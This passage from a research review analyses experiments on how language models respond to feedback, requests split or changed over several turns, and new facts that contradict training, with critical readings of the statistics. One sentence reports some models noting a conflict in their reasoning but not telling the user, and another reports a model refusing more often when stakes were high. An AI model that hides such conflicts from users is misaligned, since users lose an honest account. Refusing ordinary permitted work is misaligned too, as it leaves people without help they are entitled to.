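The improvement rate is the share of the gap to a perfect score that is closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% and a rise from 80% to 90% both give 0.5. Confident answers are more often right at the start, so a simple difference in accuracy would make them look resistant just because they have less room to improve. In this experiment, right answers never change, so the improvement rate equals the correction rate over all the rounds. The improvement rate was higher when semantic entropy was higher.

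This supports the confidence explanation less firmly than it may seem. The researchers drew the answers after the solver had read the feedback, so low entropy may partly reflect how the solver reacted to the feedback rather than how sure it was beforehand. A solver that gives many different answers is also more likely to hit the right one on a later attempt, even if it ignores the feedback, so the same relationship could appear in a test with no feedback.

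In the latitude test, Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before giving advice, and less confident answers changed more often. Showing the model its first answer also had an effect. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* were always shown their earlier answers, which may explain some of their persistence.

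Small models do something similar when they use software tools. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six models received a failed command and its error message, and all six became more likely to write that exact command again. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they wrote the failed command on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the text, regardless of the message that followed it. Separating this copying from confidence requires experiments that edit the conversation history.

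### Explanations that failed

Jiang and colleagues tested and rejected three other explanations. The first was that a model might resist corrections about subjects that appeared often in its training data. They used monthly Wikipedia views to estimate Llama 3.3's familiarity with the people and things in PopQA questions, and found no consistent relationship between this estimate and the model's accuracy.

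One experiment tested the effect of the number of reasoning steps by comparing five-digit with six-digit multiplication, using 450 problems of each kind. Llama 4 Scout initially got 2.2% of the five-digit problems and 0.9% of the six-digit problems right, but with feedback it improved more on the six-digit problems. Extra steps therefore did not make feedback less effective here, though the experiment covered only one model and one kind of arithmetic.

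The third explanation was that some questions are hard for every model. Among the questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed 5 of 14 in AIME, 2 of 29 in GPQA, and 1 of 141 in five-digit multiplication. Jiang and colleagues took this limited overlap to mean that each model has its own weaknesses.

But all three models failed on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Judging from the figures, each model failed on about 88 of roughly 1,200 MMLU Pro questions, on average. If those failures were unrelated, all three would be expected to fail together on fewer than one question, but they did so on 30. On AIME, chance would produce about one shared failure, and there were five. Most failures are still not shared by all three models, but the questions' difficulty clearly contributes to the failures on these two tasks.

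### Resistance or inability

After receiving masked feedback, the model still has to solve the problem. It might accept that its method is wrong, try the suggested one, and make an algebra mistake. A judge could reasonably call this resistance because the model failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, although a user would see it as a lack of skill.

The paper contains evidence that much of the plateau is of this kind. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without help, then grouped the questions by how often it was right. Their charts imply that, of the questions it still got wrong after feedback, between about 60% (GPQA) and 90% (multiplication) were ones it had solved less than a tenth of the time without help. The feedback did contain useful information, because Llama 3.3 eventually solved about 70 to 80% of all the questions in this hardest group.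 The rest may have been beyond it even with good hints.

Resistance is easier to identify on questions the model can do. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.3 first gave a wrong answer to 56 questions that it solved at least half the time in the 100 unaided attempts. After feedback, 5 were still wrong. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 50% chance each time would fail ten times in a row less than once in a thousand, so something in the conversation must have kept it from the right answer. Of the 235 questions it rarely solved, 78 stayed wrong, but those failures could be due to either resistance or inability.

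On multiple-choice tasks, a solver can cross off failed options without knowing any science. GPQA questions have four options, so this method would find the right answer by the fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong after ten rounds of binary feedback. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even after being told repeatedly that these were wrong. This is the paper's clearest evidence of resistance, because inability to solve the problem does not explain it.

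By contrast, the flattening of the accuracy curve shows very little about how well a model uses feedback. Suppose a solver has a 50% chance on each attempt at half the questions, a 2% chance at the other half, and gets no benefit from feedback. Its accuracy would reach 47% after three attempts but only 59% after ten, because it would solve most of the easy questions early and be left with the hard ones.

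### Retries without feedback

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from four families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, both as "students" that solve problems and as "teachers" that write feedback. It also included the control that *Feedback Friction* lacked, in which students received no feedback, only a request for a corrected solution. Students got this request only after wrong answers, so it resembles binary feedback.

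The table shows how many percentage points the students gained, on average, between their first and tenth attempts.

| Task | No feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (visual grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

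Retries alone produced about half the gain that students made with their best teacher. The last column may also slightly overstate the value of feedback, because the researchers chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. Still, good feedback added 10 to 17 points beyond retrying, so the students did use some of it.

These teachers did not know the correct answers. When Gemma 4 teachers could see the correct answers, final accuracy on the language puzzles rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Omni-MATH, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%.

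Cupiał and colleagues found that the choice of student explained far more of the variation in gains than the choice of teacher, and concluded that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. On Codeforces, for example, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 68% to about 81% with feedback, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 58% to 91%, for improvement rates of about 0.41 and 0.79. But most of this difference also appeared without feedback, when Gemma gained 27 points and GPT-OSS gained 9. Gemma may therefore be better at finding a new solution after a failure, with or without feedback.

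A correct answer straight after feedback does not prove that the feedback helped. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with a particular misconception. The stronger models usually switched to the right answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception, apparently because they solved the problem again from scratch. On a puzzle task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini both reached their best score, 18%, when the researchers simply let them continue from their saved progress. More informative feedback did not improve on that score, although it helped GPT-5 with extended reasoning reach 68%.

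### Results from newer models

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic design at Google DeepMind with GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. The teacher knew the solution but revealed it in only about 0.3% of cases. On four sets of hard problems, larger models generally gained more, but every model left many unsolved.

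In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find how the solution of a differential equation behaves at large distances. The teacher questioned its assumption that the solution becomes small there. In its reasoning, the model considered the objection and decided to keep its answer, which it then repeated exactly. After a second hint, it repeated the answer again, with no reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues present this as a failure to use precise corrections. However, the second hint was bad advice, even though the teacher had the correct solution. It suggested adding a small term to the wrong solution, which would have left its main term, and therefore the answer, unchanged.

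Their training experiments are better evidence that using feedback is partly a separate skill. They trained copies of Gemma 3 12B either on single answers or on conversations with a teacher. Both kinds of training improved first attempts about equally, but the copy trained on conversations pulled further ahead with each round of feedback. If problem-solving ability alone caused the plateau, the two copies should have stayed close.

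The quality of the feedback still matters for stronger models. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 reached 82.8% on difficult mathematics when told only whether its answers were correct, but 74.5% with written feedback from the weaker GPT-5 mini. An explanation from a model that cannot reliably solve the problem can be worse than no explanation.

Strong models now show almost no plateau on easier tasks. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) tested models on 15 programming tasks for small devices. GPT-5.4 solved 13 without feedback, all 15 when it could see whether its program passed the tests, and 14 with full details of the failures. An open model with 35 billion parameters solved 4, 8 and 10 under the same conditions, while one with 2 billion solved nothing in any of its 60 runs. GPT-5.4 failed too few tasks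 for these results to show whether it resists feedback on problems it finds hard.

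## Experiments in which the task is clarified or changed over several turns

In the feedback experiments, the model always learned that its answer was wrong. A user who clarifies or changes a request may not say that the previous answer is now wrong. The model then has to work out how much of that answer it can keep.

### An instruction in pieces

Several studies of this problem build on instructions that Laban and Hayashi split into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. The researchers used GPT-4o to propose the splits, then reviewed and edited them. They dropped an instruction if models' scores on a list of its pieces were below 80% of their scores on the original wording.

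In the snowball problem, the first of five pieces is only the question of how long it will be before the boy, Jay, is ready for the fight. The other four are that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the melting comes last, a model that has only the first four pieces can reasonably answer three hours. The last piece changes the answer to five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

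A model that recalculates from the rates will get this right, but one that adjusts its old answer might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is too short because snowballs also melt during the extra time.

The full test has about 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, answers to school arithmetic problems, table captions, and summaries of sets of documents. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations. On average, a model's score in conversation was 39% lower than its score on the complete instruction. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on arithmetic. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one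 message, they scored 95% as high as on the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

The scoring favors the conversations. A model can attempt an answer after each piece of the instruction, and Laban and Hayashi count its best attempt, but it gets only one attempt when it receives the complete instruction at once.

The drop depends on the kind of task. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not fall when they translated documents that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

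### Aptitude and unreliability

For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi took the scores from the ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

They then averaged aptitude and unreliability over all the instructions. Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six of them every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and the last one never, both are 90.

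The results were closer to the inconsistent case. Aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the better and worse runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models stay nearly as capable but "get lost" when a conversation takes a wrong turn.

These measures may make the loss of ability look smaller than it is. On the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, an instruction that a model solves in seven of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that it solves in only three. A small fall in aptitude therefore means that the model still solved most instructions in a few of the ten runs, but a user who has one conversation cares more about the average.

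Making the models less random did not make them reliable in conversation. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions dropped from 18 to 3 points. In conversation it was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user was also set to the lowest temperature. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

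In a smaller experiment with 31 long instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points when each instruction was given in one piece to 49 when it was split into two. Laban and Hayashi conclude that splitting the instructions further hardly matters, but their chart shows unreliability rising to 71 points with eight pieces.

### Answers that come too early

Laban and Hayashi's main explanation is that models answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on those answers. On programming and arithmetic, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns had an average score of 31. When the first attempt came in the last fifth, the average was 64. (On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered at once, so there was nothing to compare.)

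This is a correlation, and the instructions that lead a model to answer early may also be harder. The length of the answers is more direct evidence that models keep old assumptions. Correct programs were 27% longer on average after a conversation than after a complete instruction, and correct database queries were 14% longer. The extra length is what one would expect if models add to a previous attempt instead of starting again.

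The models also neglected some of what the user had told them. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. Part of the drop may therefore come from poor use of information from the middle of a conversation, which is a separate problem from answering too early.

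The two models in the test that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were on average 33% longer than the other models' replies, and Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies introduce more assumptions.

### Whether the model misunderstands the user

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to miscommunication instead. They argue that a provisional answer is a sensible response to an incomplete request, since developers train models to be helpful and users dislike endless questions. The misunderstanding starts when the user adds a detail without objecting to the answer. If the model answers "three hours" and Jay's friend replies only that snowballs melt, the model may treat the reply as accepting its approach and adding a fact.

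The simulated users in the test are passive and never point out a wrong assumption, though many real users would. Liu and colleagues also put the pieces of the instructions into a logical order, in case a confusing order had caused the drop, but newer models still scored much lower in conversation than on complete instructions. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

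Liu and colleagues then added a "mediator", a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for a second model to answer. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions that worked. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average rose to 72.6%. By contrast, a tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

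The second model sees only the mediator's rewritten request, which makes the user's intent clearer but also leaves out all the earlier answers. One of the mediator's sample rules is to ignore the AI's responses. According to Laban and Hayashi's explanation, removing those answers would improve results by itself, so the mediator's success does not show that misunderstanding was the cause.

An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it makes the user's intent clear while keeping the model's earlier answers in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi had already run a similar experiment. At the end of a failed conversation, the simulated user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, listed all the pieces of the task again and asked for another attempt. If the only problem were an unclear request, the model should then do about as well as when it gets the same list in a new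 conversation.

The final list only partly restored GPT-4o's performance. Across four kinds of task, the model solved 59% in ordinary conversations, 77% when the conversation ended with the list, and 91% when it received the list at the start. The final list therefore fixed a little over 40% of the failed conversations. Failed conversations involve harder tasks than average, but even if they included every task that GPT-4o could not solve from the list alone, a fully effective reminder would have fixed almost 80%. Something in the conversation continued to interfere after the user had made everything clear. Experiments that leave out the model's earlier replies can test whether those replies are responsible.

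Misunderstanding may still explain the part that the list did fix, since the list both clarified the request and told the model that it had been wrong. But when Laban and Hayashi only warned models in advance that the request would probably be incomplete and take several turns, scores rose by only about 1%.

Training has closed much of the gap, which makes it harder to defend Liu and colleagues' stronger claim that larger models and better training cannot close it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a rise from 44.7% to 71.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) raised scores from 62.6% to 75.1% with training that rewards a model for holding back when it cannot yet answer, which fits the idea that early answers cause part of the gap. Liu and colleagues argue that users leave out information that no model can recover. That can happen in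 real conversations, but in this test the user has supplied every piece by the end, and models do well when they see the same pieces in a list.

### Early commitment to one reading

Lin and colleagues, at Meta, studied requests that are ambiguous, like the memo for "tomorrow's review", rather than incomplete, like the first request in the split-instruction test. They think a model settles on one reading before the user has given it reason to, and then treats the clarification as an addition to that reading. They call this early posterior collapse, because the model behaves as if it had already assigned almost all of its updated probability (the posterior) to one reading.

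Nobody can observe these probabilities directly in a finished memo, so Lin and colleagues look for residue. Their formula is

C = max(0, φ(*y*, *z*⁻) − φ(*y*, *z*⁺)),

where *y* is the final answer, *z*⁻ is the reading that the user ruled out, *z*⁺ is the correct reading, and φ measures how strongly the answer supports a reading. If a memo supports the board reading at 0.6 and the postmortem reading at 0.5, its residue is 0.1. If the support for the postmortem reading rises to 0.7, the residue is zero, although the memo is as much like a board memo as before. The formula therefore misses traces of the old reading in an answer that mostly follows the new one.

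Lin and colleagues treat it as one possible definition and also allow any other method that detects such traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers in the experiments. The average scores can exceed 1, so a residue of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the answers or of the text was affected.

The main experiments used 290 short tasks in writing, planning and coding. Lin and colleagues gave the models equivalent information in different orders to test for early commitment. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the final answer met the clarified request.

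| Order of information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Clarification first | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 45.7 |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the explicit requirements about 74% of the time in all three orders, so it probably had not overlooked what the user said. A general preference for recent text does not easily explain the result either, because that preference should help when the clarification comes last.

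But the opening message could shape the answer without any early commitment, because models give extra weight to the start of a conversation. Lin and colleagues accept that they have not fully separated their explanation from other effects of order. If residue were the main reason for the failures, it should also have risen consistently as success fell, and they found that it did not.

### Residue in different kinds of task

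When the ambiguous request came first, coding had the most residue and the lowest success.

| Task | Success | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption is harder to remove from a program, where it may affect many functions, than from prose. This is plausible, and the residue scores are consistent with it. The success rates are weaker evidence, because the coding tasks may have been harder from the start.

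The coding results also show that models can agree with a clarification without acting on it. Models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of coding conversations but revised their answer in 86.4%. In planning, the gap was 3 points. In writing, however, models revised 94.3% of their answers but acknowledged the clarification in 84.0%, so some made the change without mentioning it. A revision does not necessarily mean success, since most coding answers changed after the clarification but most were still wrong in the order experiment.

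### Rollback and two-phase answering

If an old assumption causes the failure, telling the model to drop it should help. In a small trial, Lin and colleagues followed the clarification with an instruction to discard all earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. They call this rollback. Average residue fell from 0.100 to zero, and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%.

These percentages would fit 7 successes out of 40 conversations in one group and 11 out of 40 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, almost three quarters of the answers with no measurable residue of old assumptions still failed, so those assumptions cannot have been the only obstacle and were probably not the largest.

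Another trial compared ways to handle an ambiguous request. Models that answered directly committed to the wrong reading 40% of the time and had an average residue of 1.20. Listing their assumptions first reduced these figures to 27.3% and 0.82. Models that had to ask a question before answering never committed to a wrong reading, but still had an average residue of 0.40. A two-phase method, in which the model first settles what the user wants and then writes the answer from the clarified request, reduced both figures to zero.

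The order of these results supports Lin and colleagues' view that models should both wait for clarification and build a new answer afterwards. But the figures are consistent with groups of only ten or eleven conversations, and a model that asks a question instead of answering cannot commit to a wrong reading at that point. Lin and colleagues present both trials as checks on their explanation, not as proof that a prompt can solve the problem.

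In a separate analysis, the models' written reasoning committed to the wrong reading in only 7.5% of cases, and the final answers showed no detectable trace of that reading. Yet step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the success rate in the main comparison (44.3% with it, 43.2% without). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early commitment causes most failures. All these results come from two models of the same family, so other models may behave differently.

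### When a customer changes a request

Users sometimes replace a request that was already clear, rather than completing it or clarifying what it meant. In *Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (2025), Chen and Huang tested this with 8,001 service dialogues about hotels, trains and tourist attractions. They took existing dialogues, chose one thing the customer had asked for, and inserted a changed request straight after it. In one example, a customer asks for a college to visit, then changes the request to a park. Several turns later, the customer asks which type of attraction they are interested in, and the correct answer is only "park".

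In the harder version, the customer introduced the change with a phrase such as "in fact" and did not explicitly withdraw the old request. GPT-4 answered with only the new request 58.4% of the time and only the old one 24.5% of the time. The rest of its answers were unclear or mixed. GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model, did better, answering with only the new request 66.6% of the time and only the old one 20.7%. Chen and Huang suggest that training against malicious prompts may have made GPT-4 less likely to accept changes, but they did not test this.

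GPT-4's score rose to 70.3% when the customer said outright that the old request was a mistake and the assistant's next message confirmed the change. Clearer wording helped most when the correction was short. GPT-3.5 was right 46.7% of the time when the customer wrote only something like "In fact, park", and 71.0% of the time when the customer also withdrew the college. This supports Liu and colleagues' point about misunderstanding, since "in fact" can introduce an extra request as well as a replacement. Some of the inserted messages also kept the word "also" from the original dialogue, as in "also help me find a park", so it was reasonable for a model to remember both places.

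The edited dialogues may also have been harder because the original request probably fitted the rest of the dialogue better, which made it easier to return to. When Chen and Huang swapped the two requests, so that the original one came last, GPT-4 gave the latest request 79.8% of the time. If GPT-4 had chosen between the requests only by how recent they were, it would have done equally well in both orders.

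Later tests vary in how clearly the user cancels the old request. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests whether models follow rules that change during a conversation, some messages tell the model to forget all earlier rules and follow only the new ones. *DynaRev* (2026), a test for AI agents that use websites, is stricter about realism. Its reviewers reject a change if it is only part of what the user would naturally have said in the previous message. Many pieces of an instruction split across messages would probably fail that check, such as one that says only that Jay is fighting his sister.

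### Changes that the user accepts or rejects

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on conversations that combined instructions split across turns with changes of mind. They used 414 of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, in programming, database queries, software commands and arithmetic. Each conversation had four versions. In the plain version, the user only supplied the pieces of the instructions. In another, the user asked two questions about a requirement without changing it. In the other two, the user suggested changing a requirement, then accepted the change in one version and rejected it in the other.

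The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for individual models give the four kinds of task equal weight.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93 | 98 | 95 | 92 |
| Pieces over several turns | 64 | 63 | 62 | 55 |
| Pieces and two questions | 61 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Pieces and an accepted change | 60 | 46 | 62 | 50 |
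| Pieces and a rejected change | 54 | 60 | 59 | 47 |

Newer models therefore still perform much worse when an instruction is split over several turns, though Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are not their developers' largest models. The size of this drop cannot be compared directly with the one from 2025, because Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply, not the best attempt.

The average also hides a major improvement in programming. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 96% of the programming tasks from a complete instruction and 93% in conversation, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99% both ways. On database queries, however, five of the eight models, including both a small open model and Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks in the plain conversations. If models got lost at random, their scores would probably differ more. Some conversations may mislead every capable model in the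 same way, or the scoring may reject something they all do.

A rejected change lowered the average across the eight models by 8 points, even though it should not affect the answer. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that models solved in the plain version but then failed. After a rejected change, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected proposal, and after an accepted change, 31% contained the old requirement. This supports their idea that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as a current requirement, but leaves many of the errors unexplained, especially after accepted changes.

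The explanation fits less well for two of the newest models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, whose scores fell more after the two harmless questions than after a rejected change. Most of this drop was in programming, where Claude's score fell from 88% to 58% and Gemini's from 99% to 68%. The user had proposed nothing that the models could mistake for a requirement, so the extra turns must have lowered the scores in some other way.

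Chen and colleagues also put the proposal and its rejection in the same message as the complete instruction. Average accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, so mentioning a rejected option can lower accuracy even when the model has not already given an answer. Most of the drop came from the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 20 points and Qwen3-8B about 18, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2 and Gemini 3.7 Flash less than 1. In the stronger models, the problem arises mainly when the task is spread over several turns.

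Accuracy fell further when the user repeatedly changed their mind. In four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by about 21 points on average, compared with 8 points for four clarifying exchanges. Four more clarifying exchanges after the user's decision lowered accuracy by about 3 more points, whether the user had accepted or rejected the change.

The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why the programming results seem to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found coding the most vulnerable task. Chen and colleagues changed only the name of a function, which a model can usually update without touching the rest of the program. Lin and colleagues' clarifications could affect the form of the data or what the program had to do, so the model might need to rewrite most of the program. Even a new name sometimes caused failures. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99%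 on the original programs but only 44% when the user changed the name partway through the conversation.

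## Experiments that supply new facts before or during reasoning

A new fact, unlike a changed request, can contradict what the model learned in training. If a company has a new chief executive, for instance, the model has to use the new name and work out what follows from it, such as who now has to approve a contract.

Researchers call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which credits a 2021 paper by Longpre and colleagues with formalising the idea, lists three kinds. The text in the model's context can contradict its parametric knowledge, two parts of that text can contradict each other, or the parametric knowledge can be inconsistent, so that the model's answer depends on the wording of the question.

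A model may also have learned both an old fact and the one that replaced it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on facts that had changed over time and kept only the cases where the model could produce the newer fact. The models still gave the outdated answer by default in about 4 to 10% of these cases.

### Repeating a fact and reasoning from it

Models usually repeat what a supplied text says. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave models a single text that contradicted their training, without first prompting them to recall what they had learned. Four of the five models followed the text at least 94% of the time, even on facts they had known with high certainty. In a conversation, the model has often stated its own answer before the user corrects it, so these rates may overstate how often models follow corrections in later turns.

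Models also tend to follow false texts. For *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) chose questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models usually answered correctly, and wrote documents supporting a wrong answer to each. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older tests, only about a third of the responses pointed out a conflict. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning traces but did not mention it to the user.

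In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. An experiment that supplies only true facts cannot show whether a model makes such distinctions.

A model can repeat a new fact just by copying it, but to reason from that fact, it has to replace the old one at every step where the old one would have mattered. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in documents with invented ones and found that models then reasoned less well about the contents. Yet the models gave the original document's answer on only 1.0 to 3.2% of the reasoning questions. A model's memory can therefore affect its reasoning even if the old answer never reappears, so counting outdated answers would miss much of the effect.

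### How TRACK tests the use of new facts

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark that tests whether models can reason from facts they did not know. Its 1,500 questions are divided equally among Wikipedia, code and mathematics. Each Wikipedia question links two to six facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The code questions require particular functions from Python libraries, and the mathematics questions come with worked solutions, whose steps serve as the facts.

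The researchers first break each question into the facts it requires, about four or five on average. They ask the model about each fact ten times and count the fact as known if the correct answer is the most frequent. The model then answers the full question twice, once without help and once with the facts it lacked and an instruction to update its knowledge with them.

This procedure shows that a model lacks a fact, but not that it believes something else. The instructions for the Wikipedia questions told models always to guess, so a model that had learned an outdated name and one that had learned nothing would both fail the check. Some of TRACK's "conflicts" are therefore probably gaps in the model's knowledge.

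TRACK uses three scores:

- *Answer Pass* records whether the final answer is correct.
- *Full Knowledge Entailment* records whether the written reasoning supports every fact the question requires, including those the model already knew.
- *Holistic Pass* requires both.

In one of the paper's examples, a model must say who the British head of government is married to. Feng and colleagues collected their facts in September 2025, when the prime minister was Keir Starmer, whose wife is Victoria Starmer. A model whose training data end in 2023 would take Rishi Sunak to be prime minister and name his wife, Akshata Murty. If the model already knows who Starmer's wife is, the researchers supply only the fact that he is now prime minister. The table shows how TRACK would score four possible replies.

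| Reasoning | Final answer | Answer Pass | Full Knowledge Entailment | Holistic Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer is prime minister and is married to Victoria Starmer | Victoria Starmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starmer is prime minister, and the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty | No | No | No |
| Starmer is prime minister and is married to Victoria Starmer | Keir Starmer | No | Yes | No |
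| Sunak is prime minister and is married to Victoria Starmer | Victoria Starmer | Yes | No | No |

A model that accepts Starmer's new position but still names Murty has repeated the fact without reasoning from it. A model that states both facts and then answers "Keir Starmer" has used them but drawn the wrong conclusion. On another version of the question, which asks where the spouse was born, a model could be right by luck, because an outdated premise would still give the right answer if both spouses came from the same place.

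GPT-5 mini judges whether the reasoning supports each fact. Its instructions allow the answer to change during the reasoning, so reasoning that starts with Sunak and later settles on Starmer passes. The prompt also included a worked example of how to use a supplied fact, based on this same question about the prime minister, which is more help than most users would give.

### Large gains on Wikipedia questions

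The paper's abstract emphasises that updated facts can make performance worse, but the results depend heavily on the model and the kind of question, as the Holistic Pass scores in the table show. Each cell gives the percentage without the missing facts, then with them.

| Model | Wikipedia questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9 → 1.1 | 5.7 → 4.1 | 20.0 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 → 7.3 | 15.3 → 16.8 | 40.5 → 40.4 |
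| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 → 80.5 | 24.7 → 28.2 | 63.0 → 62.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

The Qwen models and GPT-4.1 mini improved greatly on Wikipedia questions, while the Llama models hardly changed. Model size cannot explain the difference, since the smallest Qwen model far outperformed a Llama model more than six times as large. The largest drop in the table is 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

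Other ways of supplying the facts did clearly lower scores. MeLLo, a method that splits the question into smaller ones and looks up a fact for each, lowered Llama 3.2 11B's score on mathematics from 34.8% to 20.3%. Training the models on the missing facts had little effect when each question had its own facts. On Wikipedia questions, it raised Qwen-3 1.7B's score only from 4.5% to 4.8%, compared with 83.6% when the same facts were in the prompt.

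Wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions may be easier to correct because the supplied facts can contain the answer. If a model also did not know whom Starmer was married to, the researchers would supply that fact, which includes the name the question asks for. Once GPT-4.1 mini had the facts, it gave the right final answer to 93.7% of the Wikipedia questions, but its reasoning supported all the required facts in only 71.5%. It may sometimes have picked the answer from the list of supplied facts or left out obvious steps.

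The code and mathematics averages include many questions on which the model was not missing any facts. GPT-4.1 mini lacked a fact on only 119 of the 500 code questions and 221 of the mathematics questions. On those 221, supplying the missing facts raised its Holistic Pass score from 69.3% to 86.4%, a gain of 17 points compared with the 7 in the table. On the 119 code questions, its score rose from 34.5% to 39.5%, which is within the margin of error. Qwen-3 8B barely improved on mathematics even when the researchers counted only questions with a missing fact, so the inclusion of the other questions does not fully explain the small average gains.

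### Facts for many questions at once

Feng and colleagues also gave the models the facts for 10, 100 or 500 questions in one list, so most of the list was irrelevant to the question being asked. The table shows Holistic Pass scores on Wikipedia questions. The last row is for o4-mini, a reasoning model that the researchers treated as the "thinking" counterpart of GPT-4.1 mini.

| Model | Facts for 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
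|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.6% | 59.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 80.5% | 75.5% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 77.7% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.8% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

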